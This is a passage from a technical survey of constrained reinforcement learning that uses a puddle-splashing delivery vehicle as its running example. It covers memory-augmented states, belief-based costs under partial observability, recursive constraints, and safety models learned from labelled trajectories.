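A designer could keep the counter in the training software and use it only to compute the cost. The cost would be correct, but the vehicle could not use the counter to choose its speed. With a budget of 0, a vehicle that sees the counter earns 7, while one that sees only its position must always drive slowly and earn nothing, because if it drove fast with any fixed positive probability, it would sometimes make three fast passes in a row.

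Sootla and colleagues tested this by hiding the remaining budget from the policy while still using it to compute the penalty. On a double-pendulum task, the agent became too cautious, left much of its budget unspent and performed far worse. On a single-pendulum swing-up task, hiding the budget did little harm. All the single-pendulum runs began from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget was similar at any given time and the agent had little need to observe it. A designer who tested only this second task might wrongly conclude that the policy can do without the memory.

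Sometimes the state already contains the necessary memory, as with a language model whose state is the text so far, which is enough to compute the cost of each earlier step. *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses this to prove that, when the starting budget is fixed, adding the remaining budget to the state would not improve the best achievable result. When the starting budget varies between tasks, the agent cannot infer it from its past actions, so *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes both the starting and the remaining budget in the text the agent sees at each turn.

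If the rule applies across runs, the memory must also be kept between them. The vehicle's best ten-lap run, FFSFFSFFSF, ends with a fast pass. If the counter returns to 0 before the next shift, the vehicle will begin that shift with two more fast passes, and the residents will have been splashed three times in a row. The designer can carry the counter over or, if its value is lost, start it at 2.

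### How large the memory becomes

The counter is small because only the latest unbroken series of fast passes matters. A rule about a moving window is much more demanding. Take "at most 3 violations in any 20 steps". To judge the current step, the agent needs to know which of the previous 19 steps contained violations, and there are $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ possible patterns. Any pattern with more than three violations has already broken the rule, so all of these can share one memory value. That leaves

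$$\binom{19}{0}+\binom{19}{1}+\binom{19}{2}+\binom{19}{3} = 1 + 19 + 171 + 969 = 1{,}160$$

patterns to distinguish. A few more can be merged, since a single violation 19 steps ago will leave the window before three others can join it. This reduces the number only to 1,140. For at most 3 violations in any 100 steps, the same formula gives 161,800 patterns.

If the vehicle has 1,000 positions, the 20-step rule turns them into 1.16 million combined states. Each round of a standard planning algorithm then takes 1,160 times as many updates. The work per update hardly changes, because the memory has only one possible next value for each transition. The number of memory values multiplies with each added rule, so five rules with ten values each need up to 100,000 combinations. Tracking a remaining budget can also require many memory values if costs are fractions. Yu and colleagues divide their accumulated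 violation into steps of $1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives about four million memory values for a task of 10,000 steps.

Planning often needs only the combinations that can occur. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* avoids building the full product by updating the automaton as the agent moves during learning.

Learning can take fewer samples than the state count suggests, because the designer wrote the memory's update rule and the agent does not have to discover it. If the agent sees position $s$ lead to $s'$ after action $a$, it can work out what would have happened from $(s,m)$ for every memory value $m$, so one observation gives information about 1,160 combined states. Yu and colleagues rely on this when they estimate only the original transition probabilities. An algorithm that learns without a model of the transitions does not get this benefit automatically.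 Sootla and colleagues suggest using the known update rule, but warn that the larger state in their method may require more samples than a Lagrange multiplier would.

A designer can also choose a stricter rule that needs less memory. For example, the rule could allow at most one violation in each fixed block of ten steps. Any 20 successive steps overlap at most three blocks, so they contain at most three violations. The agent needs to remember only its place in the block and whether the block already contains a violation, which takes 20 values instead of 1,160. But the stricter rule forbids two violations in the same block even when the original rule would allow them.

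### Rules that someone can state

All of these methods require someone to write the rule before training. For side effects discovered only after deployment, Srivastava and colleagues propose learning a similar automaton from labelled trajectories. When the designer knows the rule, a written version needs no labelled data and applies correctly to runs unlike any seen before. Quint and colleagues add that engineers can use established verification tools to check properties of the constraint, whatever learning algorithm they choose. The residents could also check the four-row table, which would be much harder with the weights of a neural network.

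The agent will follow the written rule exactly, even where the residents expressed it badly. When they said they would not put up with three splashes in a row, they probably did not imagine a vehicle that splashes them twice, spares them once and repeats this all day, but that is the best policy the automaton allows. If the residents object, the designer can add a limit of four splashes per run. The combined memory then has at most 15 values while both rules hold, and the vehicle's best return falls from 7 to 4.

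## When the missing fact was never recorded

The capped counter works because the vehicle can reconstruct its own driving from what it recorded, but it cannot reconstruct who was standing by the puddle. Suppose each run is one day's ten laps, and people gather at the puddle only on market days, one day in five. A splash does harm only if someone is there. People shout when they get splashed, and the vehicle has a microphone. The vehicle can then only estimate whether today is a market day, and the main way to improve the estimate is to drive fast and listen for shouts.

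### Costs that depend on a hidden state

A constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP) is a CMDP whose agent does not see the state. The true state $s_t$ contains everything that matters, including the missing fact, and the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ still depends on that state. After each action $a$, the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $Z(o \mid s', a)$, where $s'$ is the new true state. It must choose its next action based on the history $h_t$ of its actions and observations.

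The vehicle's true state is its position and whether it is a market day. A fast pass has a cost of 1 on a market day and 0 on any other day. The vehicle observes its position and any shout.

The agent can summarise its history in a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over the true states. Bayes' rule gives the update:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s)$$

The vehicle always observes its position, so its belief can be summarized by the probability that today is a market day, which starts at 0.2. If everyone who is splashed shouts, one fast pass raises this probability to 1 if there is a shout and lowers it to 0 if there is silence. If a splash on a market day brings a shout only half the time, silence lowers the probability to 0.11 after one fast pass, 0.06 after two and 0.03 after three. A slow pass leaves it unchanged.

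The belief is a memory variable with a known update rule, like the counter, and the designer can attach a per-step cost to it:

$$C(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, c(s,a)$$

The agent chooses its action from the history alone, so $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected true cost of the step given that history. The sum of these costs therefore has the same expectation as the total true cost. In principle the designer again has a CMDP, but its states are beliefs, and there can be infinitely many of them.

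### Averaging out the hidden fact

A designer who wants to keep the old state might reason that one fast pass in five harms someone, and assign each fast pass a cost of 0.2. Now suppose a vehicle drives fast on five laps but stops if someone shouts. On a market day, which is one day in five, it splashes people on its first fast pass and stops. On other days it makes five fast passes and harms nobody. On average it causes $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ harmful splashes per run but makes $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4.2$ fast passes, so its expected cost is $0.2 \times 4.2 = 0.84$.

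The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose the vehicle drives fast through the puddle on five laps, all when it is late, and only market traffic elsewhere on the route makes it late.

| Policy | Fast passes per run | Harmful splashes per run | Charge at 0.2 per fast pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on five laps regardless | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast on five laps, but stop after a shout | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
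| Fast on five laps when late | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

A budget of 0.5 would reject the second policy and allow the third, which does five times as much harm.

Let $N$ be the number of fast passes in a run, and let $M$ be 1 on market days and 0 otherwise. The expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}[NM] = \mathbb{E}[N]\,\mathbb{E}[M] + \mathrm{Cov}(N,M),$$

and the averaged cost keeps only the first term. The covariance is $-0.64$ for the vehicle that listens and $+0.80$ for the one that hurries when late. It is zero only if the vehicle's speed has nothing to do with the market.

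The belief cost is correct for all three policies. The vehicle that listens incurs a cost of 0.2 for its first fast pass and nothing more, because it either hears nothing and knows that nobody is there, or hears a shout and slows down. For the vehicle that hurries, lateness is an observation, so its belief on a late day is 1 and it incurs the full cost of five splashes on one day in five.

### When nothing in the record helps

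Without the microphone and the market traffic, the belief stays at 0.2 whatever the vehicle does, and the covariance is zero for every policy. A cost of 0.2 per fast pass is then exactly right as an average, but it doesn't help the vehicle choose when to slow down. If the vehicle drives fast on five laps every day, the people at the market are splashed five times and no one else is splashed. The vehicle can spare them only by driving more slowly every day.

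The value of a sensor depends on the budget, which is the limit on the expected number of harmful splashes. The table gives the vehicle's best return, measured as its average number of fast passes, under that limit.

| Budget | No sensor | Hears every shout | Sees people in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

With a budget of 0.2, the microphone works as well as the camera, and either helps far more than any adjustment to the cost. The microphone is useless with a budget of 0, because the vehicle has to splash someone to learn anything from it.

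If the market is always on the same weekday, adding the date to the state is enough, and the vehicle needs no extra device. A resident could also tell the depot about the market in the morning. A complaint in the evening comes too late for that day's run, but the designer would at least learn from it that the state lacks something. The designer needs to know this because a CPOMDP can only represent a hidden fact that someone has thought of and given a probability.

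*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives an example in which a vehicle can overheat on a hot plate. A controller that receives both infrared and colour images speeds up to get off the plate, while one that receives only colour images stops. Stopping keeps signs of overheating out of the controller's view but leaves the vehicle in danger. The paper attributes this failure to the missing observation, not to difficult vehicle dynamics.

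### A limit that applies only at the start

Even with the right cost and a good sensor, a limit on the expected total can permit heavy harm in some runs, because it averages over everything the agent might observe later. Suppose the vehicle can detect shouts and the budget is an average of 2 harmful splashes per run. If market days are rare enough, the vehicle can stay within that budget while driving fast on every lap of every day, causing ten harmful splashes on market days and none on others. After the first shout, the vehicle can predict that the day's total will reach ten, but continuing to drive fast is still the best policy for the problem as the designer wrote it.

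*Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) describes a robot that can pick up a cup with either hand. Each hand has a 10% chance of causing a collision, and the limit is 20%. The left hand succeeds 90% of the time and the right hand 85%, so a constrained planner chooses the left. But if the robot then observes no cup in its left hand, the probability that it has collided rises to 28%. Wang and colleagues require the limits to hold for every belief the robot might reach, and only choosing the right hand meets that requirement.

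This may not make the robot safer. Before the observation, a collision is equally likely with either hand. An empty-hand reading from the left hand is 3.5 times as likely after a collision as after a success, so by Bayes' rule it raises the robot's estimate of the probability of a collision, but it comes too late to prevent one. A rule against alarming beliefs can therefore favour an action whose bad outcomes are harder to detect.

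The rule is easier to defend when the agent can still avoid the harm. In an example from *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a rover chooses between two tunnels. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, crossing rocks costs 10, and the budget is 5. The rover's sensor is correct 80% of the time, so tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it doesn't. Because the two cases average 5, the best CPOMDP policy can stay within budget while entering tunnel A even when the sensor reports rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

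They replace the single limit with one that must hold after every history the policy can produce:

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_C^\pi(b_t) \le d$$

Here $W(h_t)$ is the sum of the discounted belief costs so far, and $V_C^\pi(b_t)$ is the expected cost still to come. After the bad reading the left side is $0 + 8$, so the rover must stay out of tunnel A. The rule can also be written as a remaining budget that the agent updates as in Sootla and colleagues' method, with the belief cost in place of the actual cost. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies all these limits, there is a deterministic policy that is optimal among those that do.

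For the vehicle with a budget of 2, the first fast pass uses 0.2. A second pass, after a shout, uses 1, and a third would bring the total to 2.2, which is over the budget. The vehicle therefore splashes people twice on market days instead of ten times, and its return falls from 10 to 8.4. The first splash counts as only 0.2, even though the shout revealed that it hit someone, because the sum uses the belief the vehicle held when it acted. Ho and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want to rule out harm that the agent could foresee, and they regard a limit on the worst case as too conservative when the state is uncertain.

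On six benchmark problems, policies from a standard CPOMDP solver broke the recursive limit in 36% to 75% of runs, and policies from the new algorithm never did. The standard solver was solving a different problem, so these rates measure how common the violations are, not how badly the solver performed. Replanning at every step with an updated belief and budget did not reliably help. It removed the violations in the simplified rover problem but cut the average reward from 12 to 6.12, and on another problem it raised the violation rate from 51% to 78%.

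The new algorithm earned less reward than the standard solver on all six problems. It earned 10 instead of 12 on the rover problem, and only 6.61 instead of 10.78 on the largest problem. Some of this gap comes from slow search. When Ho and colleagues raised the budget until it no longer limited their algorithm, the algorithm reached 14.9 in five minutes on one problem, while an unconstrained solver reached 23.9.

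Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object to both steps of the averaging, first over the states within a belief and then over future observations. Their robot plans as it goes by building a tree of possible actions and observations. It applies a probabilistic safety limit at each belief, cuts unsafe actions from the tree, and removes their contribution from its value estimates so that the estimates don't include rewards from actions it will later refuse to take. They also constrain the belief that the robot predicts after an action but before the next observation. In the cup example, the probability of a collision under that belief is 10% for either hand. Their safety guarantee covers only the part of the tree built so far.

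A stricter approach is to restrict the agent to permitted actions throughout training. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes an agent that tracks which states are possible and chooses only from the actions that a precomputed policy permits in those states. According to the paper, this may reduce the reward. For the vehicle with a microphone, a shield against any possible harmful splash would forbid the first fast pass, so the vehicle could never find out that the street was empty.

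### The price of planning with beliefs

Each action and each possible observation adds a branch to the tree of future beliefs. In Wang and colleagues' simulated kitchen, 20 steps give at least about $10^{21}$ possible plans. Their method uses a logic solver to search only for plans that meet the goal safely, and it checked about 120 plans in the largest test. Its running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles. They had to cap the number of steps because no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind without a cap. Any policy that Ho and colleagues' algorithm returns is valid, but on some problems the algorithm may never finish.

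Keeping only the recent past takes less computation. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, treat the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations as the state of an ordinary CMDP. They estimate a belief from this window and average the cost over that belief, then alternate between improving the policy and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. The learner needs the true cost of each step during training, although the policy does not take it as input, so a simulator or an extra sensor has to supply it.

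Their guarantee depends on an assumption called filter stability. If two agents start with different beliefs and then take the same action and receive the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by a factor of at least $1-\kappa$, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The error in the expected reward or cost that comes from using a window is then at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

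Subtracting this error from the budget makes any policy that is safe in the window model safe in the real process. Zaccaria and colleagues also bound how far the learner falls short of the best reward and how far it exceeds the budget after a finite number of updates. They believe they are the first to bound both together. These bounds apply to the average of all the policies produced during learning, but not to the last policy, which a designer would normally deploy.

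The market example violates the assumption. Whether it is a market day does not change during the run, and slow passes reveal nothing, so an old shout stays relevant. Suppose the window covers three laps, and the vehicle hears a shout on lap 1 and drives slowly on laps 2 to 4. By lap 5 the shout has left the window, and the model's probability of a market day returns to 0.2. A designer who knows which fact persists can fix this by adding one memory variable that records whether someone has shouted today.

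Zaccaria and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 49 cells, where the agent receives one of five noisy labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", instead of its position. They first used planners that knew the exact model to compute reference values:

| Problem | Reward | Cost (limit 0.692) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, partially observed | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Unconstrained, partially observed | 3.898 | 1.302 |
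| Constrained, fully observed | 4.162 | 0.692 |

In this grid, an agent that sees its position and obeys the limit earns more reward than one that sees only the labels and ignores the limit, so better sensing increases reward more than dropping the safety requirement does. The partially observed values are approximate, but the gaps are much larger than the sampling error.

The next table shows the learning method's results, averaged over 10,000 successive policies. The number of windows follows from the five labels and four actions.

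| Past actions in the window | Possible full windows | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

Longer windows improved both reward and safety, but even with the longest, the average cost was about a third over the limit. The theory requires much more memory. If $\kappa$ were one half, bringing $\delta(l)$ below 0.1 with the experiment's discount factor of 0.9 would take 11 past actions and about $10^{15}$ windows. Zaccaria and colleagues did not assume they knew $\kappa$ in the experiments, and they mostly set the budget without the correction recommended in the theory.

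### Safety from camera images

A camera image can contain far more than a designer would think to list, but it shows only part of the scene, and the agent has to learn which parts matter. Tomilin and colleagues state their Doom tasks as CPOMDPs for this reason. The agent sees a first-person image with a 90-degree field of view, while the game engine computes the cost from the full state.

They also tested how much of the difficulty comes from reading the image. In one task they recoloured every pixel according to the kind of object it showed, which raised the reward by 21% at a similar safety cost. In the cave task, giving the agent the distance to each pixel raised the reward by 34%. They ran that test with an algorithm that ignores costs, so the result is more about task performance than safety. The colour images already contained clues to object type and distance, but the agents had trouble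 extracting them.

*CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, compares agents that receive images with agents that receive a short list of measurements. With images, every method earned less reward and had more difficulty meeting the cost limit. In five of the eight environments, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, not even an unconstrained one, so the obstacle there was learning the task itself.

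An agent can carry a latent state instead of a window of raw images. This is a short list of numbers that a neural network updates from each new image and action. It serves as a belief, but nobody has to specify the probabilities. A network trained only to predict images and rewards can easily leave a small hazard out of that list. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, therefore also trained it to predict whether the next step would incur a cost. A second network estimates the future cost from the latent state, and a Lagrange multiplier weighs that estimate against the reward. They report results competitive with more complex methods on Safety Gym tasks.

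*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests filters that use a latent state to reject dangerous actions, including when the latent state has lost the hazard. The task is to push a ball without letting it touch a wall or a block, and the block appears only in the camera images. A latent state trained for planning did not retain the block, while one trained for safety did. When all the filters were set to miss the same share of hazards, the one using the safety-trained latent state rejected about half as many safe actions as the others.

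The same risk applies to newer methods that train robots inside a learned video model. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains policies that take images and language instructions, and it estimates collision risk from the video model's latent state. If that state omits an obstacle, the predicted cost of hitting it may be close to zero.

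## Learning a safety model from labelled trajectories

The methods so far need someone to write down what is unsafe, even when the agent cannot observe it. The residents on the delivery route may be unable to do that, but they could watch recordings of ten-lap runs and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable, without mentioning three splashes in a row. The designer can use these safety labels to train a safety model, which predicts the label of a trajectory, and then use its predictions to constrain the vehicle.

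### Judging runs instead of pricing steps

Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, object that earlier methods for avoiding side effects need a numerical penalty for each kind of effect, with no clear way to choose it. The planner they compare against uses penalties of 5 for a mild effect and 10 for a severe one. Their own method needs only categories, such as "mild", "severe" or "none", which they expect domain experts to supply more easily. Low and Kumar add that labelling can also be easier than demonstrating safe behaviour, because when the environment responds in complex ways, an expert may not know how to do the task safely but may still recognise an unsafe pattern in a recording.

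However, a label contains much less information than a set of costs. If the residents reject FFFSSSSSSS (F for a fast pass, S for a slow one), their label doesn't show which passes led them to reject it. The model has to learn this by comparing many runs, including acceptable ones such as FFSFFSFFSF.

The designer still has to choose what share of runs may be unsafe. Labels also cannot make up for a missing sensor, because the model's input is limited to what the vehicle recorded.

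### Fitting a finite state controller

Srivastava and colleagues learn a finite state controller, which works like the automaton for the residents' rule except that its transitions are probabilities estimated from labelled runs. The designer first chooses propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a step. In the paper's driving task, these are "puddle with pedestrians", "puddle without pedestrians", "high speed" and "goal reached". The designer also writes a labelling function that takes each state, action and next state and returns which propositions are true. Together, the truth values form an observation $\sigma$.

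The controller has a start node, a terminal node and some nodes in between. Two sets of probabilities govern it:

- $\delta(u' \mid u, \sigma)$ is the probability of moving from node $u$ to node $u'$ after observation $\sigma$.
- $\omega(k \mid u, \sigma)$ is the probability that the run belongs to category $k$, such as "severe", if it ends with observation $\sigma$ while the controller is in node $u$.

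The controller outputs a blank symbol until the run ends, because the category may depend on the whole trajectory. Six nodes are enough for the residents' rule: the four automaton states, a start node and a terminal node.

The training data contain each run's observations and final category, but not the nodes the controller passed through. Srivastava and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. It starts from random probabilities and repeats two steps.

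The first step estimates how likely each hidden node sequence is. Suppose only two sequences could explain a run and its label, and their probabilities under the current values are 0.06 and 0.02, so they receive weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first sequence moves from node A to node B after a fast pass and the second stays in A, the run counts as 0.75 of a move from A to B and 0.25 of a stay in A.

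The second step turns these fractional counts, added up over all runs, into new probabilities:

$$\delta(u' \mid u, \sigma) \leftarrow \frac{\text{expected moves from } u \text{ to } u' \text{ on } \sigma}{\text{expected number of times } \sigma \text{ arrives in } u}$$

The update for $\omega$ is similar, with the expected number of runs of each category that end from $u$ on $\sigma$.

Eight nodes and 30 steps give about $10^{27}$ hidden paths, too many to list. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (Srivastava, 2023) gives a forward-backward algorithm that computes the same counts by passing along each run once in each direction. The computation grows with the number of runs, their length and the square of the number of nodes.

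Expectation-maximisation can converge to a poor solution, so Srivastava starts it ten times and keeps the controller that classifies the test runs most accurately. Because this selection uses the test runs, the accuracies below are probably a little too high.

| Nodes | Accuracy, box pushing | Accuracy, driving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 69.0% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 86.0% | 89.3% |
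| 8 | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| 9 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

The controllers learned from only 75 labelled runs for box pushing and 300 for driving. This was enough partly because the designer had already chosen propositions for the facts that might matter (puddles, pedestrians and speed), so the method only had to learn how they combine over time. If the designer had not thought to include a proposition for puddles, the controller could not have discovered them.

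Some of the remaining error may come from the form of the model. In the driving task, a mild side effect means exceeding the 25% limit on fast driving through puddles. Tracking this limit requires a running total, which can take more values than seven or eight nodes can represent.

### Planning with the controller

The learned controller joins the original process in the same way as a handwritten automaton. With $L$ for the labelling function, the product process has transition probabilities

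$$P(u', s' \mid u, s, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\;\delta(u' \mid u, L(s,a,s')).$$

The agent sees both the state and the controller node. Srivastava and colleagues assume the transitions and rewards are known, so they can find a policy by linear programming. The variables are the discounted expected visit counts $\rho(u,s,a)$, and the program maximises the return $\sum \rho(u,s,a)\,r(s,a)$ subject to three groups of constraints.

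The first group makes the counts consistent, so that the visits to each combined state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals:

$$\sum_a \rho(u',s',a) = b_0(u',s') + \gamma \sum_{u,s,a} P(u',s' \mid u,s,a)\,\rho(u,s,a)$$

Here $b_0$ is the distribution over starting states. The second group limits how often each category $k$ of side effect occurs, with $u_\perp$ for the terminal node and $\alpha_k$ for the tolerance:

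$$\sum_{u,s,a} \rho(u,s,a) \sum_{s'} P(u_\perp, s' \mid u,s,a)\;\omega(k \mid u, L(s,a,s')) \le \alpha_k$$

The last constraint limits how much reward the new policy can give up. Its return must be at least $V^* - \zeta$, where $V^*$ is the best return when side effects are ignored and $\zeta$ is the slack.

The tolerance differs from the share of runs allowed to have side effects, because the visit counts are discounted and the category appears only at the end of a run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.1 allows side effects in about 13% of runs if every run lasts 30 steps, and in 27% if every run lasts 100. Discounting makes no difference when the tolerance is zero.

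The slack affects only whether a solution exists. The program selects the policy with the highest return within the tolerances, so allowing a larger loss than that policy incurs does not change the solution.

### Results in two grid worlds

Both tasks take place on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. In the first, an agent pushes a box to a goal and can dirty a rug on the way. Dirtying 1% to 25% of the rug is a mild side effect, and dirtying more is severe. The agent can keep the rug clean by wrapping the box, which has the same cost as five moves. In the second, a vehicle drives to a goal, and a slow move has twice the cost of a fast one. Driving fast through a puddle near pedestrians is a severe side effect.

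These results come from 10,000 simulated runs with both tolerances at zero. The original box-pushing policy had severe side effects in 95% of runs. The new method found no solution with a slack of 15% of the original objective value, but with 20% and 25% it had no side effects. Since the slack only determines whether a solution exists, the best policy that satisfied the learned controller must have had an objective value between 15% and 20% worse than the original. In the driving task, the original policy had side effects in every run, while the new method had none, even with 15% slack.

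A controller with about 90% accuracy can support such a result because the tolerance for side effects is zero. The planner has to avoid every route to which the controller assigns a nonzero probability of a side effect, so a false alarm reduces reward but not safety. A side effect that the controller missed would still do harm.

Zero tolerance also made the rules simpler. If none of the rug may get dirty, the agent doesn't need to track how much it has dirtied. It only needs to remember whether it wrapped the box, a fact the listed state variables omit. In the driving task, going slowly through every puddle avoids both kinds of side effect. Neither experiment required a rule such as driving fast twice and then slowing down once.

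The comparison with an earlier planner by Saisubramanian and colleagues is also less informative than it looks. That planner failed almost completely, but it failed even on side effects that depend on a single step, when given a perfect model of them. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to the planner giving each state only $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ of slack. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a total slack of 5 becomes 0.05 per state, which is too little for the agent ever to wrap the box. The new method can use the whole slack in one place. Its advantage therefore comes at least partly from a better use of slack, and the experiments don't show how much the memory adds.

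Srivastava intends the method for side effects that are frequent, avoidable and serious enough to matter, but not safety-critical. It does not yet cover continuous states or noisy labels.

### A neural network that classifies whole runs

Low and colleagues remove the need for propositions. Their safety model is a recurrent neural network, which reads a trajectory one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers forward as its memory. At the end it outputs $\hat C_i(\tau)$, the estimated probability that the trajectory $\tau$ belongs to side-effect category $i$. The constraint limits the average of this probability to $d_i$, so it is an approximate limit on the share of bad runs. With a Lagrange multiplier for each category, the objective is

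$$J_r(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat C_i(\tau)] - d_i\right).$$

The usual CMDP algorithms do not apply directly because $\hat C_i$ is a single number for the whole run, not a sum over steps. The difficulty is working out how to change the policy to reduce $\hat C_i$.

An algorithm can treat the classifier as a black box. It then makes every action in a run less likely if the run scores above the limit, and more likely if it scores below. Low and colleagues warn that this can over-correct, because the harm may come from a small part of the run.

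In the puddle example, a single run can push the update in the wrong direction. Suppose the vehicle drives fast with probability $p = 0.5$ on each lap and produces FFFSSSSSSS, which the classifier correctly rejects. Because the run contains seven slow passes and three fast ones, the algorithm makes it less likely by raising $p$. Averaged over enough runs, the updates point in the right direction, but the update from any one batch can be very noisy.

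The alternative uses the inside of the classifier. Low and colleagues assume a known transition model and write each next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and some random noise, for example

$$s_{t+1} = \mu(s_t,a_t) + \sigma(s_t,a_t)\,\xi_{t+1}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give the mean and spread of the next state, and $\xi_{t+1}$ is noise that doesn't depend on the policy. The policy's random choice of action is treated similarly. With the noise held fixed, the classifier's output is a differentiable function of the policy's parameters, so the algorithm can calculate how much a small change in each action would alter the predicted probability. It can then correct the third fast pass without changing the later slow ones.

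This works poorly when the classifier is too confident. The slope of a sigmoid output is about 2,500 times smaller at a predicted probability of 0.9999 than at 0.5, so the algorithm gets almost no gradient. Low and colleagues recommend regularising the classifier to keep its outputs away from 0 and 1, and starting the multipliers above zero so that the policy does not drift early into a region where the slope is tiny.

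They first tested both options on box pushing and driving, with side effects that depend on a single step. The penalty columns use the scores of 5 and 10 above.

| Method | Box pushing: reward | Box pushing: penalty | Driving: reward | Driving: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saisubramanian and colleagues | −30.43 | 0.76 | −26.59 | 8.24 |
| Classifier as a black box | −28.29 | 59.00 | −28.10 | 5.10 |
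| Gradient through the classifier | −26.80 | 0.30 | −25.78 | 2.97 |

Following the gradient through the classifier gave the best average on every measure. However, the difference in driving penalties is uncertain because the penalties varied widely, with standard deviations of 6.61 for the new method and 8.75 for the earlier planner. The classifier in these tests also judged single steps, so the results provide little evidence about learning from whole trajectories.

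Two further tasks did use about 200,000 labels for whole trajectories, and the classifiers reached around 99% accuracy. In the first, an agent crosses a plane and may spend at most one step of the run in a dirty zone. In the second, an agent heats a set of connected rooms without knowing that one is a server room, which must not stay above 21 °C for more than one step in a row. The target in both was no side effects in 95% of runs.

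An agent trained only for reward broke the rules almost all the time. The black-box version never met the target in the first task and failed to converge in the second. The gradient version almost always met the target in the first task by finding a path around the dirty zone. In the second task, most of its training runs also ended with a safe policy.

These policies choose actions from the current state alone, although the rules concern the whole run. This would be a serious limitation for the delivery vehicle, but it matters less in the server room. The current temperature shows whether the room is too hot, so an agent without memory can tell when the next step must be cooler. If the designer had known about the server room, they could even have expressed this rule without labels by putting a cost on every move from one hot step to another.

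### A score that adds up over the steps

Low and Kumar make two changes in SafeSAC-H, which doesn't need a known transition model. Their recurrent network assigns each step its own probability of being safe, and the policy takes the network's memory as input.

At step $t$ the network takes the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and its memory $h_t$, and outputs $\log P_t$, the logarithm of the probability that this step is safe given what came before. It also updates the memory to $h_{t+1}$. The trajectory's score is the product of the probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

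$$\log P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log P_t$$

The training data label trajectories and segments of them, never single steps. For a safe run, training pushes every $\log P_t$ towards zero, but for an unsafe run, one very negative value is enough to bring the sum down. For the delivery vehicle, a well-trained network might give the third successive fast pass a probability of 0.01 and every other pass a probability close to 1. The designer attached a cost to the same step when writing the counter by hand. The labels alone don't guarantee this credit assignment.

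The policy chooses its action based on both $s_t$ and $h_t$. In effect, the network learns a state augmentation, with $h_t$ replacing the counter and $-\log P_t$ serving as the per-step cost.

To train the policy, Low and Kumar start from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience and favours some randomness in the agent's actions. They treat a high reward and a safe step as events, with probabilities $e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$ and $P_t$, and look for the policy whose runs best match the runs one would expect if all these events occurred. This leads to maximising

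$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \log P_t - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,h_t)\right].$$

The last term rewards randomness. In practice, one network estimates future reward, another estimates future $\log P_t$, and a multiplier $\lambda$ on the second estimate sets the weight given to safety. The agent can also reuse the runs that trained the safety model, once the model has added its memory and probabilities to them. Low and Kumar attribute SafeSAC-H's early lead in reward over the unconstrained agent on two tasks to this reuse.

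### The Jensen bound

The constraint Low and Kumar want is that the average score of a trajectory is at least $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\exp\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log P_t\right)\right] \ge d$$

The exponential of a sum is awkward to estimate step by step. They replace it by using Jensen's inequality, according to which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. It is therefore enough to require

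$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log P_t\right] \ge \log d.$$

This is an ordinary CMDP constraint on pairs of state and memory. The per-step cost is $-\log P_t$, and for $d = 0.9$ the budget is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$.

The replacement is safe but can be far too strict. Suppose 95 trajectories in 100 score 1 and the other five score 0.01. The average score is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.95$, comfortably above the target of 0.9. The bound uses the average logarithm instead:

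$$\exp(0.05 \times \log 0.01) \approx 0.79$$

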